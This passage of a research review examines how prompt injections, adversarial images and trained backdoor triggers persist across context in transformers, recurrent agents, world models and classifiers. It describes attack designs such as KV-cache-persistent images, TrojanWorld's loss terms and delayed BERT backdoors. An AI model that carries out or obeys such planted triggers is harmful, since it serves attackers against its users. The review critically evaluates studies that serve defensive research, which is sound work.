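An eight-turn test was closer to ordinary use. In 32 conversations per condition, the user wrote in English and kept asking the 1.5B model for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, the French share of the replies was 0.90 in the first turn and between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, and 78 per cent of the conversations stayed in French throughout. Boosts that grew with length raised that figure to 84 or 91 per cent, depending on their strength, and constant boosts of the same average size raised it to 84 or 88 per cent. Xiang treats these differences as trends because there were so few conversations. They suggest that extra attention to the instruction helps, and that whether it grows with distance doesn't matter much. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because each English message from the user also pushes the model away from French.

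If an attacker plants a dormant instruction, one that waits for a particular question, the model's replies do not renew it as they renew the French instruction. It can take effect only if the model attends to the original again or if later tokens carry a hidden trace of it.

### An image that still works after its removal

*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) showed that later tokens can carry such a trace. The paper built on an earlier attack in which someone alters an image's pixels almost imperceptibly. A model given the image converses normally until the user asks a certain kind of question, such as which stock to buy, and then gives the attacker's answer. In the original attack, the image stays in the context. When Dobre and colleagues masked it just before the question, so that no further token could attend to it, the original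 attack had a success rate of 0 per cent, and the model declined to recommend a stock, as it normally would.

They then optimised new images to succeed after being masked. Once masked, an image could act only through the keys and values of the turns in between, which were computed while it was visible and stayed in the cache. On Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a transformer that reads images and text, these attacks succeeded in about 80 to 90 per cent of cases for two of the four target answers and in 40 to 60 per cent for the other two. An attack counted as successful only if the target answer did not also appear in an earlier reply. Success rates were similar in a version of the test where the model could see the image only during the first turn.

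An attack's effect can therefore persist after its source is removed, even in a model without a recurrent layer. In this case, the attacker needed access to the model's weights to adjust the image by following gradients back through the cache. Dobre and colleagues obtained a similar effect in a text-only model, but with optimised token vectors that nobody could type into a web page. They also cite concurrent work by Zhang and co-workers in which an optimised text prefix left an attacker's goal in the cached states of harmless text. None of these attacks used an ordinary injected sentence, and the failure of the original image attack gives no reason to expect that such a sentence would survive masking.

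Success was nearly certain when little text separated the image from the question, but it fell as the conversation grew, dropping to about 20 per cent for the weakest target at the longest distances. Dobre and colleagues had optimised these images on conversations with at most six harmless turns. In a further experiment with 20 images and the stock recommendation, they varied this limit and tested conversations of up to 100 turns, or about 40,000 tokens. After 100 turns, images optimised on up to 12 turns succeeded in 85 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for those optimised on up to 6. Raising the limit to 20 turns brought no further gain.

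Those percentages overstate typical success because they count only the best of three versions of each image, chosen by its results in the evaluation. Averaged over all three, the rates were 42 and 23 per cent. The image also remained visible throughout the 100 turns and disappeared only when the question came, so it could influence every turn directly. The experiment therefore does not show that the effect of a single early exposure lasts for 40,000 tokens.

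To find out what carried the attack, Dobre and colleagues ran the same conversation with the altered image and with the clean one, then swapped parts of the two caches. With the text held fixed, the attack never worked when the cache came from the clean image. When they paired a conversation written under the clean image with a cache computed with the altered one, the attack still worked in 57 per cent of the cases where it had originally succeeded, and in 92 per cent for images optimised to act after a single exposure. The attack therefore depended on the cache rather than the wording of the replies, whereas in Xiang's experiments the French text carried it.

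The two papers' findings are consistent. Xiang measured how ordinary prompts fade on average, while Dobre and colleagues searched for inputs that fade unusually slowly, at lengths where the theorem's bound is far too loose to rule them out. Masking the image removes the direct route and leaves only relay. Relay weakens for ordinary text during training but evidently remains strong enough to carry an optimised input's influence.

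The attack can survive the deletion of the conversation. Some systems shorten a long context by having the model write a summary, then deleting everything before it but keeping the summary's cached keys and values. Dobre and colleagues simulated this and again kept the best of three images. If the image was visible until the model finished the summary, the attack worked in 96 per cent of cases directly afterwards and 78 per cent after four more turns. If the image had disappeared after the first turn, the rates were 76 and 56 per cent. None of these summaries contained the target answer. Recomputing the cache from the summary's text would remove the influence, but systems keep the cache to avoid that recomputation.

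Gemma-4-12B is a useful comparison with hybrids because 40 of its 48 layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Despite this restriction, the attack worked in more than 90 per cent of conversations with up to three harmless turns and in 73 per cent of those with six. The attack's influence must have passed through the eight layers with full attention or from one window to the next.

### Planted content over 10 and 20 turns

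Researchers have tested ordinary planted text less carefully. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted four kinds of content in language models, continued with unrelated turns, and then asked questions to test whether the content still had an effect. A second language model judged the answers. The table gives the number of runs in which the planted content showed in the answers at the beginning and at the end. The two Qwen models had identical results.

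| Planted content | Llama-3.1-8B, turns 0 and 10 | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B, turns 0 and 20 | GPT-4o-mini, turns 0 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10/10, 10/10 | 5/5, 5/5 | 5/5, 5/5 |
| Instruction | 10/10, 10/10 | 0/5, 0/5 | 0/5, 5/5 |
| Persona or style | 9/10, 1/10 | 5/5, 0/5 | 3/5, 5/5 |
| False fact | 0/10, 0/10 | 0/5, 5/5 | 0/5, 0/5 |

Only preferences, such as always recommending one programming language, lasted in every model. A planted persona faded in three models and became more common in the fourth. False facts and instructions sometimes had no effect at first but appeared in every run by turn 20, which gradual fading would not explain. Wang suggests that models trained to stay consistent with their context reinforce whatever is already in it.

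The samples are too small for precise rates. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate of only 57 per cent, and ten out of ten with 72 per cent. The distances are also modest, because Wang capped replies at 512 tokens, which limits 20 turns to about 10,000 tokens of model output. Two of Wang's methods for planting content, system prompts and tools registered under familiar names, can show the model that content again at every turn. When they do, persistence is weak evidence about the model's memory.

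Wang also tried to correct models by telling them to check that their answer did not adopt any injected preference or instruction. The share of contaminated answers stayed at 75 per cent in GPT-4o-mini, with 100 runs per condition. With 20 runs per condition, it fell from 100 to 55 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 100 to 80 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but rose from 70 to 80 in Claude Sonnet 4, a difference of two runs. Planted content can thus affect answers despite a general warning in the same context, though such a warning is weaker than telling the model exactly which sentence to ignore.

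### Whether legitimate instructions fade in the same way

Legitimate instructions can fade much faster than Wang's planted preferences. *DIAL* (2026), which proposes a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction, includes a test with ten-turn conversations. The first message asked the model to express a certain concept in its writing, and judges scored each reply from 0 to 2. The score fell from 1.44 in the first turn to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 the model scored without any instruction. When every message repeated the instruction, the tenth-turn score was 1.27, so the model could still comply late in a conversation. The model was apparently Gemma-2-9B, a transformer, since the training resources reported for this test match that model's.

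Dilution probably does not explain the loss of more than half the effect after a single exchange. The instruction arrived in the same message as the first request, so the model may have taken it to apply only to that request, as a person might. The French instruction, by contrast, was in the system prompt and explicitly covered all answers, and it held for eight turns in most conversations.

A model's trained manner can also change over a conversation, although this is not a case of an early instruction fading. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, took snapshots of long coding sessions and asked models unrelated questions at different points, such as what their favourite programming language was. In a fresh chat, many models reply that they have no preferences. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower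 after part of a real session than after filler text of the same length.

Across 57 sessions, this drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way in, and declined slightly afterwards instead of building up with distance. Summarising the context hardly changed it, but a reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects to the real one, which suggests that the kind of text in the context displaced the trained manner. The size of the effect is uncertain because the average change in the 57-session test was positive or negative depending on which model judged the answers. Ding and colleagues selected models by maker, not architecture, so their results describe current assistants in general better than they describe transformers.

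None of these studies tested the same sentence both as a planted attack and as a legitimate instruction, with the model, position and distance held fixed. Xiang's theorem would apply equally to both, since it doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt. In practice, developers train models to prioritise system prompts over text from tools, which might make legitimate instructions last longer, but attackers can optimise their inputs to persist.

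The existing results suggest that how long an instruction lasts depends more on what it asks for than on whether it is legitimate. Planted personas faded in three of Wang's four models, much as the requested concept did in *DIAL*. Planted preferences lasted, perhaps because the test questions were about the subject of the preference and so drew attention back to it. A writing style has no such cue, and once a few replies have dropped it, they become examples of writing without it. A comparison between a transformer and a recurrent model therefore needs the same instruction and final question in both. Otherwise, a planted preference in one could seem to outlast a requested style in the other for reasons unrelated to architecture.

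## Backdoors trained to outlast their trigger

An attacker who controls training can reward a model for carrying a signal forward. Researchers can leave that reward out to see how much of the persistence comes from the architecture alone. Most of the evidence concerns agents in simulated worlds, where researchers can show a trigger briefly, remove it and record what the agent does next.

### A trigger that appears for one step

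In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained an LSTM agent to cross a square grid from the bottom row to a destination at the top while avoiding randomly placed holes. At each step, the agent observes only the three-by-three block of squares around it. The user wants it to go to the top right, but the attacker wants it to go to the top left if a coloured patch has appeared in its view, even for a single step.

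Training used two versions of this world. In the normal version, the agent earned 1 for reaching the user's destination and −1 for falling into a hole or ending up in the wrong place. In the other, the patch appeared at a random step, and the attacker's rewards replaced the user's from then on. Before each episode, the training program picked a version at random, favouring the one in which the agent was doing worse.

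Once the patch has disappeared, the agent can't distinguish the two versions from what it currently sees. It can succeed in both only if its state records whether the patch has appeared, so the reward directly reinforces persistence.

The agent had two LSTM layers, with 64 and 32 units, and trained on 17×17 grids with 30 holes. Yang and colleagues then tested it on grids of other sizes, with 1,000 trials each. After seeing the patch, it reached the attacker's destination in 99.6 per cent of trials on 27×27 grids with 27 holes, but in only 54.9 per cent on 7×7 grids with 7 holes. They suggest that on such a small grid the LSTM's cells had not settled by the time the patch appeared. Going from the bottom to the top of a 27×27 grid takes at least 26 moves, so the signal had to last for tens of steps, which is short by the standards of language models.

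Yang and colleagues looked for where the agent kept the signal by recording its internal values over 350 runs in each version, with the patch always at step 12. They did the same for a clean agent. In both agents, some units reacted briefly to the patch and returned to normal, while others hardly reacted. Only the backdoored agent had units whose values shifted when the patch appeared and stayed shifted, which engineers call a step response.

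They then changed the values of some of these units by hand while the agent was under way. The agent still avoided holes but switched from the user's destination to the attacker's, or the reverse. The patch did not cause the switch, so the state itself must have carried the goal. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the intervention worked. They conjecture that an LSTM stores this kind of long-term information in very few cells.

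An LSTM cell holds a value only as long as its gates keep their settings, and ordinary observations can disturb those settings. On a 23×23 grid without holes, the agent went to the attacker's destination although no patch had appeared. It did so in all 1,000 trials, but these count as one failure because every trial is the same without holes. The units with the step response had drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30. In another run, the patch had appeared, but the units dropped back at about step 20 and the agent did not reach the attacker's destination.

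Most of these accidents occurred on grids quite unlike those used in training. The agent had learned to keep the signal through familiar observations, but unfamiliar ones could create or erase it. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also erase it on purpose, using a second trigger to return the agent to normal behaviour, which would make the attack harder to notice.

### TrojanWorld

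In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked agents with and without a recurrent state, whereas Yang and colleagues did not compare their LSTM with an agent that lacks one. The *TrojanWorld* agents all use a world model, a learned simulator that turns camera images into a compact internal state and predicts how that state would change after a given action. A separate module then chooses the action. DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer update a recurrent state at every step and use an actor, a network that maps the internal state directly to an action. TD-MPC2 works from a short window of recent observations and uses a planner, which samples many sequences of actions, scores their predicted outcomes and carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence.

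The attacker trains and publishes the world model but does not tamper with the decision module. The trigger is a magenta sphere in the simulated scene. Nothing can collide with it, so it changes the images but not the physics. It appears halfway through an episode and stays for about 16 per cent of the episode. The attacker wants the agent to produce a fixed target action, 0.5 in every dimension, both while the sphere is visible and after it disappears.

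Huang and colleagues start from a clean agent and continue training its world model with the loss

L = L_wm + L_f + λₐLₐ + λ_c L_c

where L_wm is the world model's ordinary loss and the λ's are weights. The other terms correspond to the attack's three objectives.

Lₐ, which they call Decision-Reflective Induction, ties the sphere to the target action. For an agent with an actor, it is the average of

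‖μ(z) − a†‖² / d

over the steps at which the sphere is visible. Here z is the state that the world model infers, μ is the frozen actor, a† is the target action and d is the number of action dimensions. Gradients pass through the actor without changing it. The world model therefore learns to produce states to which an unmodified actor responds with the target action. A planner's search is not differentiable, so for TD-MPC2 the loss works on the scores instead. It pushes the score of the target action above the scores of its strongest competitors by a set margin.

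L_f, or Clean Behavior Anchoring, keeps the agent's decisions close to the original ones whenever the sphere has never appeared.

L_c, or Causal Propagation, is the term that trains persistence. It applies the same loss as Lₐ to the steps just after the sphere disappears, up to 8 for the two recurrent agents and up to 2 for TD-MPC2. The states at these steps come from real later images rather than the model's own predictions, so the attack has to survive updates from images without the sphere.

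The main measure is the action error, ‖a − a†‖ / √d, which is 0 when the agent produces exactly the target action. The table gives the average error after the sphere is removed, over as many steps as it had been visible. Figures in brackets are for unpoisoned agents. Each figure is an average over two tasks, with 10 episodes per condition.

| Benchmark | DreamerV3 | R2-Dreamer | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
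| DeepMind Control | 0.138 (0.961) | 0.033 (0.945) | 0.866 (0.880) |
| MetaWorld | 0.251 (0.889) | 0.250 (0.933) | 0.702 (0.775) |
| MyoSuite | 0.020 (1.032) | 0.014 (1.141) | not tested |
| RoboDesk | 0.305 (1.154) | 0.379 (1.165) | 0.981 (1.029) |

The attack worked on all three agents while the sphere was visible. On DeepMind Control, where agents move simulated bodies, the errors during exposure were 0.030 for DreamerV3, 0.026 for R2-Dreamer and 0.217 for TD-MPC2. After the sphere was removed, the recurrent agents stayed close to the target action, but TD-MPC2 behaved almost like an unpoisoned agent.

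Huang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between DreamerV3's action and the target at each step of four tasks. The similarity is 1 when both point in the same direction. After the sphere was removed, it averaged 0.948 over the rest of the episode for spinning an object with a finger (Finger Spin) and 1.000 for turning a key. It decayed gradually for opening a drawer and pushing a button, averaging 0.732 and 0.704.

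On Finger Spin the sphere was visible for 80 steps, which implies an episode of about 500 steps, with about 170 remaining after the sphere was removed. Training with L_c covered only the first 8 of those. The influence lasted about twenty times as long as the period covered in training, so an attacker need not train on every distance at which a backdoor is meant to work.

### What recurrence does without the persistence objective

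DreamerV3 has a recurrent state even if the attacker doesn't train it to retain the trigger, so Huang and colleagues removed one objective at a time and repeated the attack on two tasks. On Finger Spin, the full attack gave an error of 0.017 during exposure and 0.008 afterwards. Without L_c, the error was 0.018 during exposure but 0.799 afterwards. An unpoisoned agent had an error of 0.927. On the drawer task, removing L_c raised the later error from 0.269 to 0.609, compared with 0.888 for an unpoisoned agent.

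Recurrence alone did not produce the persistence. A model with the same architecture, which the sphere controlled just as strongly while it was visible, mostly returned to normal behaviour once the sphere was gone.

However, the agent did not revert at once, since both errors stayed below the unpoisoned level. Measured over windows of 80 steps for Finger Spin and 16 for the drawer task, the gaps are consistent with the agent following the target for about 11 more steps on Finger Spin and 8 on the drawer task, then reverting completely. This rough calculation, based on averages over 10 episodes, suggests that untrained carry-over lasts about ten steps, compared with at least 170 after training.

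Dropping Lₐ and keeping L_c affected persistence much less. On Finger Spin, the error was 0.117 during exposure and 0.008 afterwards. Training only on the steps after removal was enough to produce nearly the whole attack, presumably because the model cannot act on the sphere later unless it detects the sphere when it appears.

*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) provides a second test of an attack without a persistence objective, meaning that none of its loss terms concerns what happens after the trigger disappears. The attacker also releases a poisoned world model, but the victim then uses only clean data to train a new actor on it or run a planner with it. The poisoned model maps any image containing the trigger to one chosen point in its internal state space. Around that point, it predicts that the target action keeps things stable. When the victim trains an actor,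 the model also predicts that every other action leads to a bad outcome. The victim's own training or planning then leads to the target action.

Riaño and colleagues measured persistence and found almost none. In tests of a planner that controls a simulated arm, they showed the trigger from step 100 to step 199. Averaged over 30 episodes, the cosine similarity between the agent's action and the target action was 0.02 before the trigger, 0.88 during it and 0.06 after it. The agent went on to complete its task every time. An actor that was trained on DreamerV3's world model and controlled a walking figure also returned to its normal behaviour when the trigger disappeared.

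The DreamerV3 result appears to confirm the ablation in TrojanWorld, which concerns the same type of agent, but the ablation is better evidence. TrojanWorld's full attack shows that the same agent could retain the signal. Riaño and colleagues write that the world model is discarded when the victim deploys the actor, so it is unclear whether anything in the DreamerV3 test carried a recurrent state from one step to the next. If nothing did, the influence could not have persisted, and the result is weak evidence about recurrence.

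### Memory, planning or posture

The gap between the recurrent agents and TD-MPC2 is large, but the agents differ in more than memory. For example, TD-MPC2 plans. An actor gives the same response to the same state every time, so a faint trace of the sphere may be enough to keep it on the target action. A planner scores new candidates at every step, and a faint trace may not change which one scores highest.

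Planning did not protect TD-MPC2 while the sphere was in view. When Huang and colleagues kept the sphere visible for a whole Finger Spin episode, the action error was 0.05 and the agent lost 99.8 per cent of its normal return. When the sphere was visible for only 16 per cent of the episode, starting at the midpoint, the agent lost 17.9 per cent, roughly in proportion to the exposure. Huang and colleagues conclude that TD-MPC2 responds to the trigger but does not retain it. That is plausible, but the test doesn't show that a planner with a recurrent state would have retained it. Testing that would require an attack on a recurrent planner, or on an actor that works from a short window.

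The training horizons also differ, with L_c covering 8 steps after removal for the recurrent agents but only 2 for TD-MPC2. The measure could hardly have detected a two-step effect. If TD-MPC2's error on DeepMind Control had stayed at 0.217 for two steps after removal and then jumped to the unpoisoned 0.880, the average over an 80-step window would have been 0.863, close to the measured 0.866. The effect in TD-MPC2 may therefore have lasted for the two steps its training required, or not persisted at all.

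A longer horizon might not have helped much, though, because once the sphere has left TD-MPC2's short window, the agent's input contains no direct record of it to learn from. The recurrent agents went far beyond their 8 steps. The difference in horizon makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The position of the agent's body is a more serious complication. While the sphere is visible, the agent repeats an action that makes no sense for its task, which can leave its body in an unusual position. The camera still shows that position after the sphere has gone. A world model could learn to produce the target action in response to the body's position, without retaining anything about the sphere.

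The ablation counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that an odd position by itself keeps an agent on the target action. Without L_c, DreamerV3 followed the target action just as closely during exposure, so its body presumably ended up in much the same position, but it mostly reverted. Riaño and colleagues' walking figure also reverted, even though the target action wrecks its gait.

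But L_c trains the model on the moments when the body is out of place and the sphere has just disappeared. The model can reduce this loss by retaining the sphere or by reacting to the body's position, and the ablation does not show which it learned. The very long persistence on Finger Spin fits either explanation, because a body that keeps receiving the same action may stay in the same position.

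A backdoor could also persist through the agent's own actions. In Huang and colleagues' formulation, the world model infers its state from past actions as well as past observations. Once the agent takes the target action, that action becomes part of the next input, and training could teach the model to continue it. Each target action would then lead to the next, much as a transformer that has begun writing in French continues in French, so the state would not have to hold a signal for more than one step.

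Huang and colleagues projected the internal states of two agents onto a plane and found that, under attack, the states moved into a region associated with the target action and stayed there after the sphere disappeared. They consider this consistent with a recurrent state that carries a bias toward the target action, but caution that it does not establish a formal attractor. The result is equally consistent with the other two explanations, since a body in an odd position or a repeated action would also keep the state there.

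One could separate these possibilities by clearing the recurrent state just after the sphere disappears, while leaving the body where it is. If the agent still produced the target action, the cause would be what the camera shows. One could also copy the state into an agent whose body had never left its normal position. Yang and colleagues came closer to this by changing the units and leaving the agent's position as it was. Their evidence that the recurrent state holds the signal is therefore more direct, although their agent was much smaller.

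Task failure after the sphere has gone is even weaker evidence of memory. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the target action undid a button push that the agent had already completed, and in another it diverted the arm from a drawer. Both episodes ended in failure after the sphere had gone, but an agent that forgot the sphere immediately could also fail if it had too little time to recover.

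### Persistence within a context window

TD-MPC2 is not a transformer, so TrojanWorld compares long memory with short memory, not recurrence with attention. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing attention in *TrojanTO*, which attacked the Decision Transformer and two related designs. These models treat control as sequence prediction. They predict the next action from the states, actions and desired future rewards of the last few steps.

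The attacker fine-tunes a finished model, poisoning only about 0.3 per cent of the trajectories. The trigger is a change to three of the numbers describing the agent's state at one step. Training alternates between adjusting these changes and adjusting the model, so that the trigger and target action become closely linked. Manipulating the rewards is central to attacks such as Yang and colleagues', but it made hardly any difference here because these models learn to imitate recorded actions and do not directly maximise reward.

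In the basic attack, the model produces the target action only at the step with the trigger. For a persistent version, Dai and colleagues trained models to keep producing it for 5, 10 or 15 more steps. They report the harmonic mean of the attack success rate and the model's performance on clean input relative to the original model.

| Further steps | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
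| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

The score hardly depends on the duration. Even the lowest value, 0.847, implies an attack success rate of at least 73 per cent if the attacked model does no better on clean input than the original. An attacker can thus train persistence into a model with no recurrent state. This is persistence over distance, because the trigger is still in the input.

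Dai and colleagues state that the effect ends when the trigger leaves the context window, which in these models is shorter than 20 steps. They give no measurements beyond 15 steps, so this claim rests on the architecture. The argument is strong for the trigger itself, since a model cannot attend to anything outside its window. But the actions the model took under the trigger stay in the window after the trigger has left. A model that had learned to continue a run of target actions could refill its window with them indefinitely. The tested durations are too short to show whether that happens.

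The 20-step window was chosen for these control tasks and isn't inherent to attention. Kimi K3, with its million-token window, would keep the trigger's entry available throughout almost any conversation. The contrast between 15 steps in TrojanTO and about 170 in DreamerV3 therefore doesn't show that recurrent models hold planted signals longer than transformers do. It reflects a difference in how they lose those signals. A trigger in a window stays fully available until it drops out at a known step, while a trigger in a recurrent state has no fixed limit but can fade or be disrupted by an unfamiliar observation at any time.

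### Backdoors that wait

In all these attacks the behaviour changes as soon as the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues suggested that an agent could instead behave normally after seeing the trigger and change course only when a critical decision came up. They compared the trigger to a virus with an incubation period. An investigator would then have difficulty connecting the change in behaviour to the trigger. An LSTM's output gate makes this delay possible in principle, but they did not build such an agent.

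Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that activates only after a delay, though in a transformer rather than a recurrent model. They took BERT, which classifies texts, and added a module that counts how many inputs have contained exactly two of four trigger words. Until the count reaches a threshold, the module hides those words from the model's attention, so the classifier works normally. After that, the module adds a large bonus to the score of the attacker's chosen label every time the trigger words occur.

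With the threshold set at 500 exposures, the attack almost never succeeded before the 400th and only occasionally between the 400th and the 500th. After the 500th, it succeeded on 98.7 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs across four datasets. Accuracy on clean text stayed within one percentage point of an unpoisoned classifier's. The timing rule switches the backdoor on when a / (O + 1)ᵇ falls below c, where O is the number of exposures. With the listed values of a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 500, that would happen after 22 exposures, not 500, so the measured success curve is better evidence of the delay than the formula.

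BERT processes each text from scratch, and the count is in effect a separate program variable that resets when someone reloads the model, so the delay doesn't show how long a neural network's state retains a trigger. The attacker also has to alter the model's structure, not just its weights. Ding and colleagues concede that someone who examined the components by hand might find the module.

A recurrent state could in principle do the counting itself, within one long input. Suppose that each trigger adds 1 to a channel with decay factor a, and that a trigger arrives every g tokens. The total then approaches

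1 / (1 − aᵍ)

With a = 0.999 and a trigger every 100 tokens, the total levels off at about 10.5, so the channel holds almost the same value after 50 exposures as after 500. The total can reach 500 only if a is at least 0.99998. *Stuffed Mamba* measured some heads in Mamba-2 that forget even more slowly than that. An SSM could therefore count several hundred triggers in principle, but it would lose the count whenever the software started a new request with an empty state. The arithmetic also does not show that training would find this solution, or that other text would leave the channel undisturbed.

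Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in State-Space Models*, predicts that SSMs are vulnerable to their own kind of delayed backdoor. A trigger would leave a trace in the state, and the model would act on that trace thousands of steps later. The paper lists the experiment to test this as pending and offers only theoretical predictions for it, so the long delay is still a hypothesis.

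Parmar measured how sensitive an SSM's output is to changes in its state. In a pilot experiment, an optimiser searched for the most damaging perturbation to add directly to the state. Under a setting that Parmar calls loose coupling, the perturbation it found changed the output 156 times as much as a random one did. A form of regularisation called tight coupling suppressed the effect completely. The result indicates that a few directions in the state can matter far more than the rest, which would help an attacker who could alter the state along them. But someone who controls only the input cannot set the state to arbitrary values, and the ratio does not show how long a perturbation lasts.

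In a second pilot, Parmar inserted targeted material into the input genomic sequences and counted the steps at which the state differed from that of a clean run by more than a set threshold. Targeted insertions exceeded the threshold at 51.9 per cent of steps, against 8.6 per cent for random insertions. Chosen input can therefore displace the state for much of a sequence, but this result does not show whether the displacement changed what the model did or how far from the insertion it reached.

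The paper's formal definition of a delayed attack is also weaker than the prediction. It requires only that the trigger lie within the first k steps and that the state differ from the clean run's by more than the threshold at some step from k onwards. A difference that vanished one step after the trigger, or that never affected the output, would satisfy this definition.

The prediction is plausible because Gu and Dao's small Mamba model recalled a token after a million others. But a backdoor would have to last in a model that also handles ordinary text. The longest delay measured in any of these recurrent agents is about 170 steps, and the agent was already acting on the trigger throughout.

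## Backdoors in text and image classifiers

A classifier reads its whole input and gives one answer, which makes it simpler to study than an agent that keeps acting after a trigger disappears. A recurrent classifier answers after reading the last word. If it retains recent words better than earlier ones, a backdoor should work better the later its trigger appears. The trigger's position should matter less in a transformer.

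### The trigger's position in a text

The oldest results concern LSTMs. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) attacked a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their attacker can add training examples but knows nothing about the model's design, whereas Yang and colleagues' attacker runs the whole training process. Dai and Chen inserted a neutral sentence at a random place in negative reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence, and labelled the results positive. They then inserted the same sentence into 300 test reviews and counted how many the model classified as positive. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over five runs.

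| Poisoning rate | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 57.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 |
| 1% | 82.0 | 90.3 | 95.5 |
| 2% | 96.8 | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| 5% | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, the attacker needed only 50 poisoned reviews for a training set of 10,000. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed between 83.5 and 84.4 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for a clean model, so a user would hardly have noticed the difference.

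An LSTM can thus learn to react to a sentence anywhere in a review, but the experiment doesn't test whether a trigger's effect weakens as the model reads further past it. Dai and Chen don't break down their results by position, and their LSTM is bidirectional, so one half reads the review forwards and the other backwards. A trigger in the opening sentence comes early for the forward half but almost last for the backward half. The reviews were under 500 words, so every trigger was within about 250 words of the end of one of the two readings.

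In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) compared triggers placed at the first, middle or last word of a text. They attacked LSTMs that classify IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. One kind of trigger alters a few characters of the word at the chosen position, so that the model no longer recognises it. The next table gives the success rates, in per cent, for the LSTM on IMDB at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

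| Size of the alteration (edit distance) | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5 | 71.8 | 100 |
| 2 | 90.8 | 93.1 | 99.9 |
| 3 | 100 | 99.6 | 100 |

The end position is best or tied for best in every row, which fits a recency effect. Under simple recency, the middle should also always beat the start, but for the smallest alteration the start was almost 18 points better.

Two other kinds of trigger in *BadNL* replace or add a whole word, with a different word for each text, which would also make keyword-based detection harder. When a language model suggested words to suit the context, triggers at the start and end of the text both worked slightly better on the LSTMs than triggers in the middle. In one IMDB setting, the start beat the end by 96.5 per cent to 95.3. Rare synonyms worked best at the end, but the synonyms there also happened to be rarer, and Chen and colleagues found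 that rare words make slightly better triggers because ordinary texts seldom contain them. The result for synonyms is therefore weak evidence about the effect of position.

Triggers in the middle of a review may be weaker because their position is less regular. The first word always enters an empty state and the last word always comes just before the answer, but the number of words before and after the middle one varies from review to review. An LSTM could learn the two fixed positions more easily. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the differences between positions disappear once the trigger is conspicuous enough.

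A success rate of about 90 per cent for a trigger at the first word is not surprising. Over 300 words, a decay factor of 0.99 per word leaves 5 per cent of a signal, while 0.999 leaves 74 per cent. A small adjustment to the forget gate is therefore enough to preserve most of the signal, and training on poisoned data encourages that adjustment. Success rates also don't show how strong the remaining signal was, only whether it was strong enough to produce the attacker's label. In most of the *BadNL* experiments, every training text had a poisoned copy, so half of the data was poisoned. Most success rates were close to 100 per cent, which made any effect of the trigger's position hard to see.

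The transformer results in *BadNL* come from BERT, fine-tuned on a different dataset, SST-5. The altered-character trigger worked on 100 per cent of texts at all three positions. This could reflect either attention or the shortness of the texts, since SST-5 reviews are single sentences and even an LSTM would have little time to forget the trigger. BERT was also much larger than the LSTM and had been pretrained on a great deal of other text. Separating the effect of architecture from these differences would require attacking both models with the same long reviews and a low poisoning rate.

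When Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the altered texts with the originals, they noticed triggers most easily at the start and least easily in the middle. An attacker who fears human readers may therefore prefer the middle, even though LSTMs did worst with triggers there.

These experiments predate the recurrent language models in use today. A brief arXiv search for a backdoor trained into a Mamba language model found none. The closest match was work by Le Mercier and colleagues, who attack through the input text without altering the training. The search did not cover hybrids or RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, so such a study may exist.

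### Images read as sequences

Researchers have attacked Mamba models that classify images. Such a model cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and feeds the vectors to the update rule one after another, as if they were words. With 14 rows of 14 patches, the model reads 196 patches, and each patch comes 14 steps after the one directly above it. According to *BadViM* (Wu and Zhang, 2025), the state after the last patch in a model called Vision Mamba represents the whole image, and the classifier uses that state.

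Vision Mamba is bidirectional, according to the title of the paper that introduced it, and VMamba, a related design that *BadScan* (Deshmukh, Nagaonkar and colleagues, 2024) attacked, scans the patches in four directions. A patch in the top left corner therefore doesn't correspond to the first word of a text, because it comes first in one scan and last in the reverse scan. With 196 patches, every patch is within 98 steps of the end of at least one of these two scans, which is a short distance even compared with the length of an email.

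Patch order is therefore only a rough stand-in for early and late text. Position in an image is also correlated with content. Corners usually show background, so a trigger there may work better or worse than one in the centre for reasons unrelated to memory. An image classifier also generates no text, so its output cannot keep a trigger active, as the model's own output did for a French instruction in Xiang's experiments.

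### Whether vision SSMs resist older attacks

Nagaonkar, Tripathi and Mishra (2025), in *When Visual State Space Model Meets Backdoor Attacks*, compared VMamba with a vision transformer (ViT), convolutional networks (ResNets), and MLP-mixer, which combines image patches through fully connected layers. They found VMamba the least susceptible. They then designed new attacks based on QR decomposition, which factors a matrix into two simpler ones. One version swaps rows and columns. The table gives this version's success rate (%) at making the models label warplanes as speedboats.

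| Rows and columns swapped | ResNet-18 | ViT | MLP-mixer | VMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68.8 | 46.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 |
| 100 | 74.8 | 54.0 | 40.0 | 49.2 |
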